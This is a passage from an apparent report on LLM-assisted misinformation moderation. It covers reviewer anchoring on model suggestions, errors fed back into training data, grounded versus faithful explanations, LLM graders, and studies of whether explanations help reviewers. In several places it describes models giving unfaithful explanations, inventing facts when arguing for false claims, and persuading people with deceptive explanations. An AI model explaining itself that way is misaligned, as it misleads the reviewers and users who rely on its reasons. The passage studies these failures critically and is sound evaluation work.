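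Some of the suggestions may have been improvements. People choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for speakers' characteristics in several languages, people re-examined items on which the original labels and an LLM had disagreed. Most of the original labels were right, but the original labellers had often missed about half of the labels that applied. The researchers selected those items because of the disagreement, so omissions were probably less common in the whole collection.

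Schroeder and colleagues' F1 scores don't show whether the models' suggestions usefully reminded people of correct labels or anchored them. Scoring GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen only Llama's suggestions could help distinguish the two. GPT-4's score should rise there too if suggestions mainly remind people of correct labels, but much less if people mostly accept whatever they see. Either way, a model's score is not independent evidence of its quality when its own suggestions have influenced the reference labels.

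Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be particularly easy to influence and that specialists might resist more. Misinformation reviewers can also check many of their decisions against evidence. They can use a reverse image search to establish that a photograph is old, but not to decide whether a speaker's remark is about "trust". Suggestions therefore probably influence reviewers less on categories they can verify, while the effect on categories such as satire or conspiracy theory is probably closer to this experiment's result.

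### Four experts and a model's list of topics

An earlier study found a similar effect among experts. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four specialists in international policy to assign topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. On all four interviews, the expert who saw the suggestions agreed more with GPT-4 than the expert who didn't.

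Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. The suggestions were highlighted in the long interviews they were reading, which may have let them skim. The speeds come from only three experts, because a fourth was interrupted and left out. The study is too small to estimate either effect reliably, but it suggests that expertise alone doesn't prevent anchoring.

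Choi and colleagues also had the experts write the category scheme. Two of them drew up a list of topics using suggestions from GPT-4, and the other two worked without any. The pair with suggestions mostly grouped or deleted them and ended with 12 topics, while the other pair ended with 27. The two pairs read different interviews, which could explain some of the gap. The final list of 20 topics that all four agreed on included five that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. If a platform asks a model to propose its misinformation categories, the list could similarly omit a rare but serious kind, and reviewers would have no correct category to move those posts to.

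### Agreement that the model creates

Showing reviewers the model's suggested category can make them look more consistent than they are. The two reviewers in the first example agreed on 70% of posts, with a kappa of 0.40. Suppose they see the model's category, and each accepts it automatically for four posts in five. They decide the rest for themselves, and each reviewer's choice matches the model's 60% of the time.

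| What the two reviewers do | Share of posts | How often they agree | Contribution to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept the suggestion | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| One accepts and the other decides | 32% | 60% | 19% |
| Both decide for themselves | 4% | 70% | 3% |

The two reviewers' agreement rises to 86%. If the two categories are still equally common, their kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.72. But neither reviewer has learned anything about the categories, and the model's suggestions could be wrong on 40% of the posts, so the higher agreement doesn't show that their labels are better. Beck and colleagues make the same point about earlier research, some of which treated high agreement between people who had seen the same suggestions as a sign of high quality.

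A fall in the number of category changes is therefore as hard to interpret as a fall in the overturn rate.

### When corrections become training data

Platforms such as Meta use past reviewer decisions to train their models, so a category that a reviewer wrongly accepts can come back as a confirmed label. In the table of category changes, reviewers left 150 of the model's 200 "health" posts where they were. Suppose a blind check shows that 40 of those 150 also had old photographs and, under the platform's rule, belonged in "repurposed media". The error would then spread in several steps:

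1. The model assigns "health" to 80 posts that belong in "repurposed media".
2. Reviewers move 40 of them and accept the other 40.
3. The platform stores all 80 decisions as human labels, with nothing to distinguish a considered judgment from a quick click.
4. The next model trains on 80 similar posts, half with one label and half with the other.
5. When that model suggests "health" for a new post of this kind, a reviewer may accept it again and add another confirmed error.

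The platform's measurements would not reveal the problem because they score the model against the reviewers' decisions. By that standard, the model was right on 150 of its 200 "health" posts, or 75%, but its real precision was 55%, with 110 posts correctly labeled.

Retraining can still help, since the 40 corrections contain information that the first model lacked. But the remaining mistakes are systematic. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they started from suggested labels than when they worked alone. A model can often learn a rule despite a few random errors, because they point in different directions, but it is more likely to learn a systematic error as though it were the rule.

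One possible remedy is to have people recheck the labels that differ most from the retrained model's predictions. *FAST²* (Yu and Menzies, 2017) tested this in a simulation of researchers screening thousands of papers for literature reviews. A model learned from each decision and selected the next paper to show. The simulated reviewers marked only 70% of the relevant papers they saw as relevant, and 30% of the papers they marked as relevant were irrelevant.

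| Response to reviewers' errors | Share of error-free recall that the system kept |
|---|---|
| No rechecking | 73% |
| Two reviewers for every paper, and a third if they disagree | 80% |
| Rechecking the labels that the model disputes most | 92% |

Rechecking disputed labels did better than having at least two people read everything, and it usually took less work. But the simulated errors were random, so the model had a good chance of detecting them. Rechecking can therefore find careless corrections, but it is a poor way to find anchored errors, where the reviewer accepted the model's own wrong suggestion. If the model still makes the same mistake, its answer will match the label, and the label won't be rechecked.

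### Safeguards for category labels

A platform can find the model's errors that reviewers accepted only if some reviewers choose a category before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* applied this rule to all its labelling because of the two anchoring studies. A platform could apply it to a random sample. If two reviewers each labelled 60 of the day's 400 upheld posts at two minutes a post, the work would take four hours of their combined time, plus time for a third person to settle disagreements.

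The platform can also measure anchoring directly by hiding the suggested category on a random sample of posts. Suppose reviewers choose the model's category on 92 of 100 posts where they can see it and on 60 of 100 where they can't. The difference is 32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21 to 43. This shows how strongly the suggestion influences reviewers, but an adjudicator would still have to determine whether they were right more often with it or without it.

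What the platform stores is just as important. If it overwrites the model's category with the reviewer's, nobody can later work out what happened. A useful record keeps these separately:

- the model's category and the version of the model
- each reviewer's first choice, and whether she had seen the suggestion
- the final category and who settled any disagreement
- the version of the rules in force that day

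With these records, the platform can limit model scoring to labels from people who had not seen the suggestion. It can still train on the other labels at a lower weight, and it can exclude or convert labels made before a rule changed.

Fridman and colleagues followed part of this approach. They trained a model on labels their two researchers had agreed on, and one of the two then labelled another 960 posts without seeing the model's answers. The model was 83% accurate against those labels. Labelling blind prevented the model's answers from anchoring the researcher's, but the model had learned partly from that researcher's judgments. Someone who had not labelled the training data would have provided a more independent test.

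The platform also has to decide how to handle honest disagreement. If two reviewers choose "health" and one chooses "repurposed media", a majority vote discards the third opinion. The platform could instead train the model on the split, labelling the post two-thirds "health" and one-third "repurposed media" to reflect its ambiguity. Cook and colleagues found that this can make a model worse if some of the disagreement comes from mistakes. They got their best results by combining split labels with the reliability scores, so that a post counted for more if a reliable student had labelled it. However, they tested the models only on posts where two students had agreed with reasonable confidence, so the results don't show how well the method handles posts that people find hard to categorise.

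## Whether LLM explanations are accurate

An LLM's explanation of a flag can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another, so a platform has to decide which kind of accuracy it wants before measuring it.

### Four properties of an explanation

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | The post really is misinformation, or really isn't | Compare the verdict with a reference label |
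| Grounded | The cited evidence supports the explanation's statements | Check each statement against its source |
| Faithful | The stated reasons are the ones that drove the prediction | Remove or alter a stated reason and see whether the prediction changes |
| Stable | The model gives the same verdict and reasons when it runs again | Run the model many times on the same post |

Suppose a model flags the garlic-water post, writes that no treatment cures measles in two days, and links to a health agency's page that confirms this. The verdict is right and the explanation is grounded. Engineers then delete "Doctors confirm" from the caption, and the misinformation score falls from 0.87 to 0.41. When they restore those words and replace the medical claim, so that the caption reads "Doctors confirm: garlic water tastes better cold", the score is 0.84. The model seems to have reacted to a phrase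 common in the misinformation it trained on. Its explanation is unfaithful, and the model would probably flag accurate medical advice that began with the same two words.

Suppose instead that the model writes that the photograph is AI-generated. The verdict is still right because the cure is false, but the explanation is wrong because the photograph is a real one of a flood's aftermath. A reviewer who checks only the verdict would uphold the flag and leave the false reason in place. If the platform showed the user that reason, she could produce the original photograph and make a correct decision look like a mistake.

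Explanations are especially likely to be unfaithful when a classifier produces the score and an LLM writes the explanation afterwards. The LLM may find excellent arguments against the post, but it has no information about how the classifier reached its score.

### What the tests can miss

To test whether an explanation is grounded, a person or a model splits it into statements and looks for each one in the cited source. The source may support a statement, contradict it or not mention it. If the explanation of the garlic flag linked to a page that only listed measles symptoms, its statement about treatment would be true but ungrounded. A grounded statement can also be false if the source is wrong.

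Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can read a model's reasons directly, so researchers have to change something and observe the effect. They can change the post, as the engineers did above, or change the explanation and ask a model for a new verdict. Changing the explanation shows only how its text affects a later verdict, so it can't show why a model flagged a post if the model did so before writing anything.

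Removing one reason at a time can also mislead. The garlic post has two faults, a false cure and an old photograph. A model that recognised both might still flag the post after engineers removed either one, so each reason would look irrelevant.

Repeated sampling can hide a similar problem if the platform counts only verdicts. Of 50 runs on the garlic post, 46 might conclude that it is misinformation, 26 because of the medicine and 20 because of the photograph. The confidence score would be 0.92, but a reviewer who saw the explanation from a single run would learn only one of the two reasons.

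### Deleting one step at a time

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, deleted steps from explanations of misinformation verdicts to find out which ones mattered. LLMs had written these explanations as a series of checks, usually more than ten, on matters such as the source of a claim and its plausibility. The researchers scored each step as follows:

**contribution of a step = log P(verdict | whole explanation) − log P(verdict | explanation without the step)**

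P is the probability that a small model, Qwen3-4B, assigns to the verdict given the claim and the explanation. Suppose the model assigns "misinformation" a probability of 90% with the whole explanation and 60% without the sentence about measles treatment. That sentence contributes log(0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 0.41, using natural logarithms. If deleting a remark about the caption's tone raises the probability to 92%, the remark contributes −0.02.

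Wang and colleagues call an explanation unnecessary if many of its steps are useless. They test whether an explanation is sufficient by ranking its steps by contribution and counting how many of the top ones a model needs to support the verdict as strongly as the whole explanation does.

Even when the verdict was correct, 43% of the steps contributed negatively. Only 2.8% of explanations with correct verdicts passed the sufficiency test with two steps, and 12.9% passed with four or fewer.

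Most contributions were close to zero. If the steps had no effect, random noise would make about half of the contributions negative. The 43% that were negative therefore suggest that many steps do nothing, not that they push the model towards the wrong verdict. The share was almost the same, 42%, for explanations with wrong verdicts.

The sufficiency test is also stricter than it appears. As printed, it requires the log probability from the top steps to be at least 0.99 times the log probability from the whole explanation. Log probabilities are negative, so multiplying by 0.99 makes the threshold slightly higher. The shortened explanation therefore has to be slightly more convincing than the whole one. If the whole explanation gives 90%, for example, the shortened one has to give at least 90.1%.

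A more basic limitation is that the scores measure how much each step influences Qwen3-4B, which didn't write the explanations. They don't show what led to the original model's verdict or whether a step is true. A false statement that the hospital photograph is AI-generated could easily get a high score.

The scores do seem useful for choosing explanations to train smaller models, as intended. The researchers average the contributions of an explanation's steps and multiply by the share of steps that aren't negative. For example, four steps that contribute 0.40, 0.20, 0.02 and −0.02 average 0.15, and three of the four aren't negative, so the score is 0.11. If an LLM pads the same explanation with six steps that contribute −0.01 each, the score falls to 0.016. The full method also lowers an explanation's score if its three best steps make the rest redundant, and favours influential lines of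 argument that recur when other LLMs explain the same claim.

The researchers used this method to select 200,000 explanations. After training on these explanations, Qwen3-4B averaged 83.1% accuracy across four test sets, compared with 75.8% after training on 598,000 explanations chosen only because their verdicts were right.

Longer explanations were often worse. Practically every step contributed negatively in nearly half of those by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This model also called too many genuine items fake. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of checks it made, since a single doubtful detail could decide the verdict. For example, it judged a news article about coral bleaching likely to be fake, partly because a figure of 99.7% seemed extreme and the phrase "very very severe" seemed informal.

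The newly trained Qwen3-4B correctly labeled the same article real, but its explanation wrongly dated the article's statistics to 2016–2017. The article describes a later bleaching event and mentions 2017 only as the year of the previous record.

The researchers' quality ratings could miss this kind of error. A larger Qwen model rated how misleading each explanation was by how well it matched the correct verdict, and did not check the explanation against sources. The same model had also written some of the training explanations.

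### Planting errors in explanations

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, put known errors into explanations to test whether a model checking the answers would notice. Their main task was answering general-knowledge questions, not judging misinformation. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered each of 400 questions and explained its answers. In a separate call, the same model received the evidence, the answer and the explanation, and judged whether the answer was supported.

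The researchers changed only the explanation, keeping the evidence and the answer the same. They either reworded the explanation without changing its meaning or added an error, such as a wrong place or date. The table gives the share of judgments about support that changed, as a range across three sets of questions.

| Change to the explanation | Model told to check the explanation | Model not told to check it |
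|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 1% to 4% | 0% to 2.5% |
| Planted error | 34% to 55% | 10% to 22% |

Random variation can't explain the effect of the planted errors. When Zhang and Wu reran the model on all 400 questions without changing anything, only six judgments about support changed.

A changed judgment may be good or bad. In one case, an error planted in the explanation changed Fiorello La Guardia from mayor of New York to mayor of Chicago, and the model rejected a correct answer. In another, the error changed a record company's headquarters from Santa Monica to New York City, and the model still accepted the explanation. An audit of 42 valid planted errors found 13 cases like the first and 16 like the second.

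Part of the problem was that the model had to give a single judgment on both the answer and the explanation. On 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu asked separately whether the evidence supported the answer and whether the explanation was consistent with the evidence. With planted errors, the model's answer was yes 84% to 90% of the time for the first question, but only 11% to 12% of the time for the second. A moderation form that offers only "uphold" and "overturn" creates the same problem for reviewers, who need a way to keep a correct flag while rejecting a false explanation for it.

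Zhang and Wu also audited 100 unaltered explanations and found that 11 conflicted with the evidence or the answer. They call these explanations "unfaithful", but in this report's terms they were ungrounded, because the audit didn't test what had driven the model's answers. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 19%.

The rate also varied with the kind of question. Eight of the 11 were among the 34 explanations from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, and the other three were among the remaining 66 explanations. An explanation of the garlic flag might therefore need more careful checking if it traced the photograph to a flood, the flood to another country and the caption to an older rumour, rather than relying on a single medical fact.

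The part of the study closest to misinformation review used SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims. There, planted errors changed the model's verdict on the claim itself in 34% to 45% of cases. If a platform has one model explain a flag and another confirm it, an error in the explanation could reverse the decision.

A DeepSeek model designed for step-by-step reasoning was much less affected. On one set of questions, planted errors changed only 2% to 8% of its judgments about support. The model may have based its judgments on the evidence and largely ignored the explanations, which would protect it from the errors but leave the explanations with little purpose.

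### Health notes and headlines

X's Community Notes provide more direct evidence on misinformation, since each note briefly explains why a post is misleading. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), Wu, Fu and colleagues used 15 LLMs to write notes on health posts that volunteers had already corrected. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged whether the sources were relevant and whether the note represented them accurately. The researchers call the second property correctness, but it measures whether the note is grounded in its sources.

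Other volunteers had found 634 of the original volunteer-written notes helpful, but only 75% of these passed both checks. When OpenAI's o3 wrote its own versions using sources it had found itself, 94% passed both, compared with 60% for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison is unfair to the volunteers. GPT-4.1 received only the passage from each source that best matched the post. The LLMs had written their notes from those same passages, but a volunteer could have used anything in the source, so an accurate statement from another paragraph could look unsupported. Some of the failures were real, though. One volunteer answered a claim about COVID-19 vaccines and heart disease with a link to a page that didn't mention the vaccines.

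All of these percentages depend on GPT-4.1's judgments, which three graduate students checked. At least two of the three agreed with each of the 100 relevance judgments they saw, and with 99 of 100 correctness judgments. But the students saw the model's label and reasoning and decided whether both were acceptable, so anchoring could account for some of the agreement. The researchers describe this as a sanity check, and it doesn't show how often the students would have chosen the same label independently.

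In a University of Maryland study, six journalists assessed LLM explanations for 60 headlines, and the explanations were weaker where annotators disagreed. If that is also true of flags, reviewers would get weaker explanations on the posts where they most need help. Sixty headlines is a small sample, but subject experts in the CIViC study also found major problems in 14% of GPT-4.1's explanations.

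### A second LLM as the grader

Having people check every explanation would be expensive, so platforms and researchers may want a second LLM to do it. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate that a grade costs about $0.017 from an LLM and $0.60 from three people who each spend a minute on it. They also compared LLM graders with the majority label from three of the researchers on a sample of explanations. In those explanations, models discussed whether an image would persuade people to do something, such as make coffee at home, rather than whether a post was misinformation.

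OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether a verdict followed from its explanation with 99.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases). It was much worse at judging whether the image supported the explanation, scoring 57.1% where guessing would score 50%. Only the second task requires comparing the text with the image. For example, GPT-5 accepted a reference to "security personnel" when the image showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges.

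Splitting each explanation into separate facts raised balanced accuracy to 65.3%, but the grader then rejected many explanations that people had accepted. The researchers reached 80.1% by rewriting the instructions, adding five worked examples and switching to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although they had partly designed this grader around errors they had found earlier. They also tested it on 300 new explanations, which is a fairer test.

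| | People: grounded | People: ungrounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: grounded | 238 | 9 | 247 |
| Grader: ungrounded | 33 | 20 | 53 |
| Total | 271 | 29 | 300 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that people also accepted 96.4% of the explanations that the grader accepted. But people accepted 90.3% of all 300 explanations, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with them on 271, more than Astra's 258.

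Astra is more useful for deciding which explanations people should check. If people read the 53 explanations it rejected, they would find 20 of the 29 ungrounded ones, compared with about five in a random 53. Astra approved the other nine, so those would still reach reviewers.

It isn't clear whether an LLM would do better or worse with misinformation. Comparing an explanation with a written source may be easier than comparing it with an image, but a medical paper can be long and technical. A platform could find out by having people label a sample of explanations without seeing the grader's answers. It also shouldn't let a model grade its own work, as GPT-4.1 did for some of the notes in Wu and colleagues' study, because a model that misreads a source may misread it the same way again.

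### When a grounded explanation is enough

A reviewer deciding on one post may not need a faithful explanation of why the model flagged it. If the model links to a page showing that no treatment cures measles in two days, she can read the page and uphold the flag, even if something else triggered it. On this view, platforms should focus on accurate statements and good sources, which reviewers can check, and not worry about faithfulness, which they can't.

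Making explanations better grounded in an image doesn't necessarily make them more faithful to how the model reached its verdict. Lee and colleagues trained four small models on explanations by larger ones, and the average share of grounded explanations rose from 61.5% to 79.3%. To test something closer to faithfulness, they edited each image to weaken the evidence the model had cited and measured whether its confidence in its verdict fell. After training, confidence fell less often on average, most noticeably in one of the four models. The small models may have learned from the larger models' explanations to mention accurate details that had little effect on their own verdicts. However, people judged only about three-quarters of the edits successful, and an edit can accidentally change other parts of an image.

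Faithfulness matters more when a platform wants to know why its model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose reviewers overturn 100 flags on accurate health posts that begin "Doctors confirm", and each explanation gives a lack of medical evidence as the reason. Engineers who believed the explanations might give the model more medical sources, which wouldn't help if the phrase was the cause. To test the phrase, they could delete it from all 100 posts and rerun the model. If 70 of the flags disappear, but only five do when they delete two other words instead, the phrase is probably responsible. They could then add accurate posts containing it to the training data. Griffin and Stallman's argument that reviewers need to understand what triggered a flag applies here, although the engineers would identify the trigger by altering posts, not by reading the explanations.

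Faithfulness also matters when a model removes a post without human review and the platform tells the user why. The platform has no reviewer's reasons to pass on, and a grounded but unfaithful explanation misleads the user about why the model removed the post. She might correct the medical claim, post again with the same opening words and lose the second post too.

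## Whether explanations make reviewers more accurate

An explanation helps a reviewer only if she makes better decisions with it than without it, and that depends partly on what she would see otherwise. An explanation of the garlic flag is more useful than a bare score of 0.87, but it may be much less useful than a health agency's page about measles.

In some experiments on this question, people judge an AI's output, as a reviewer does, while in others they decide what to believe about a claim or post, as an ordinary reader does. Readers do well if they believe correct labels, but reviewers also have to find the incorrect ones.

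### Faster than search and about as accurate

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared LLM explanations with search results. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each and asked whether each claim was true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people, and half of them were true. Each of five groups had 16 people and saw something different:

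- the claim alone
- the claim and ten Wikipedia paragraphs that search software had picked out
- the claim and a short explanation by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which included a verdict
- the claim and two arguments by GPT-3.5, one that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the claim, the ten paragraphs and the explanation with a verdict

GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the paragraphs.

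People who read the explanation were 74% accurate and those who read the paragraphs were 73% accurate, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the paragraphs. At those speeds, reviewing 600 flags would take about 10 hours with explanations and 25 with paragraphs.

But people who read the explanations were slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5, so they would have done better by copying its verdict every time. The results look even worse when we separate the claims GPT-3.5 got right from those it got wrong.

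| What crowdworkers saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted the AI. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

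The people who did reject a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (about 41% of these cases). For example, GPT-3.5 said a claim about where a man had died and been buried was false, then gave details that showed it was true. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so reviewers might have fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

### Why two-sided explanations did not beat search

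A two-sided explanation gives the best case for and against a claim and leaves the decision to the person. This reduced over-reliance, as Si and colleagues had hoped. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right, because people no longer had a correct verdict to follow. People were not significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the ten paragraphs on either set of claims.

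An LLM can argue for a false statement by inventing facts. One false claim in the study was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. When arguing for the claim, the LLM repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. When arguing against it, the LLM correctly ranked him fifth. A reader could not tell from the two arguments alone which rank was correct, but could look it up if given the relevant paragraph.

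People mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing, so their choices depended on the quality of the writing as much as on the facts. In other cases GPT-3.5 failed to produce an argument for its assigned side, so both arguments reached the same answer and people adopted it. For the garlic post, a model's argument for the cure might be that garlic kills some bacteria in the laboratory. This is irrelevant because measles is caused by a virus, but a reviewer who didn't know that could find it persuasive.

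Applying the five groups' accuracy to the hypothetical queue of 600 flags, 200 of them wrong, shows what these differences could mean for a platform.

| What reviewers see | Right flags upheld, of 400 | Wrong flags overturned, of 200 | Correct decisions, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 244 | 98 | 342 |
| Ten paragraphs | 316 | 108 | 424 |
| Explanation with a verdict | 348 | 70 | 418 |
| Arguments for both sides | 292 | 112 | 404 |
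| Paragraphs and explanation | 348 | 86 | 434 |

A platform that accepted every flag would make 400 correct decisions. Ten hours of review with explanations would add only 18.

Paragraphs and explanation together do best in this calculation. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offers no benefit over paragraphs alone, but with 16 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, the combination took slightly longer than paragraphs alone (2.7 minutes per claim), and people caught fewer of the AI's errors with it.

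### 208 crowdworkers with the evidence one click away

Warren and colleagues found much less harm from explanations. The AI was right on four of the eight claims each person saw and wrong on the other four. All 208 participants could open two evidence documents in the same window as the verdict, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions:

- **Verdict explanation:** the text used the evidence to argue for the AI's verdict.
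- **Uncertainty explanation:** the text pointed out which parts of the evidence made the AI more or less certain, such as two passages that disagreed.
- **No explanation:** one sentence restated the verdict and the certainty percentage.

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the claim misrepresented a quotation about badly placed windmills. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases that raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Some participants found this format contradictory or confusing.

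| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong, though the study can't rule out a small effect. Each group made about 280 decisions on wrong advice, so the true result with verdict explanations could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points lower to 12 points higher than with no explanation. The range is probably somewhat wider, because each person contributed four of those decisions. Si and colleagues found that accuracy fell 14 points compared with seeing only the claim, but a fall that large seems unlikely here.

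Warren and colleagues attribute much of this to the evidence. Only three of the 208 people never opened it, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The researchers cite earlier studies in which people followed links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Having the evidence in the same window probably made checking easier, and the instructions and five-minute limit may also have encouraged people to use it.

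However, every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without it. The explanations also seem to have replaced some of the checking, since far fewer people opened every document when they were given an explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

The evidence was also unusually useful. One of the documents about windmills was a fact-check that rejected the claim, and a reviewer checking an hour-old rumour would have no such document. The researchers withheld the source names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, but participants still tried to guess the sources. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, which is risky because statistics can be made up.

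### Checking answers against an article

A study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found more harm. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 crowdworkers to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up 30% of the answers on average.

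One group could read the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer. The third saw an LLM's explanation of the answer but could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct decision | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
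| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Accepting a right answer counts towards both accuracy and the acceptance rate. Catching a wrong answer counts only towards accuracy, and missing one counts only towards acceptance. The difference between the two rates therefore shows how many errors people caught:

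**share of wrong answers caught = ½ × [1 − (acceptance rate − accuracy) ÷ 0.30]**

For the explanation group, this is ½ × [1 − (0.865 − 0.808) ÷ 0.30], or about 40%.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. People who saw the three paragraphs instead rejected about one in six correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm the answer.

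The explanations were biased toward supporting the answers because the researchers told the LLM to justify each one, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants had read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, so they had good reason to take its support seriously. A platform would create the same problem if it had a model justify every flag and presented the result to reviewers as a second opinion.

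The type of answer mattered too. For simple facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues looked for this difference only after their main analysis, so it needs testing again. If it holds for misinformation, an explanation might do little harm when a reviewer checks where a photograph came from, but more when she decides whether a long post misrepresents a study.

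The explanations also increased trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The explanation group rated its trust in that AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. All three groups trusted their supporting material about equally, so a platform that surveyed reviewers only about the explanations would have missed this difference.

### Exam problems that people could not check

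Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested high school graduates who had almost nothing to rely on except the explanation. Participants judged answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

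| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

A reasoning trace is the text that some models produce before they answer. Another model wrote the one-sided explanation after R1 had answered, arguing that R1's answer was right.

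Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures don't fully support this. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column of the table), was highest in the group that saw no explanation. One-sided explanations raised the acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4, so people became slightly more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that the group without explanations did badly because it knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

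Two-sided explanations are more encouraging, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 decisions, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance, including the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations in how many wrong answers people accepted.

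How helpful people found an explanation was a poor indicator of whether it made them more accurate. People rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided one 72% of the time, even though they were slightly more accurate with the two-sided explanation. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgments were right.

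### Readers who judge posts

The most impressive benefits come from studies of ordinary readers. *MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated news feed to test whether American crowdworkers could tell true headlines from false ones before and after opening a fact-check.

| What the fact-check contained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A true or false label | 55% | 79% |
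| A statement that an AI model had checked the claim | 52% | 91% |
| A statement that human fact-checkers had checked the claim | 56% | 90% |
| An explanation by GPT-4 | 52% | 94% |

The labels were always right, so a reader who believed every one would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore shows that explanations persuade readers to accept correct labels, but not whether readers would notice a wrong one. The generic statement about an AI model did almost as well as GPT-4's explanation, even though it gave no reason specific to the headline. Gabriel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which an LLM's deceptive explanations were as effective as honest ones.

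GPT-4's explanations improved readers' judgment, but not always their behaviour. After seeing the explanations, readers reported 38% of false headlines, up from 3%, but they also shared 7%, up from 4%. The researchers suggest that some may have shared the headlines to discuss the fact-check with others.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested explanations without showing readers the AI's verdict. GPT-4o wrote content explanations, which covered a claim's wording, such as emotional language, and social explanations, which covered who had made the claim and that person's record. In the first of two experiments, 213 crowdworkers each judged eight claims about COVID-19.

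| What readers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.7% |
| Content explanation | 73.1% |
| Social explanation | 70.6% |
| Both, pointing to the same verdict | 85.1% |
| Both, pointing to opposite verdicts | 60.6% |

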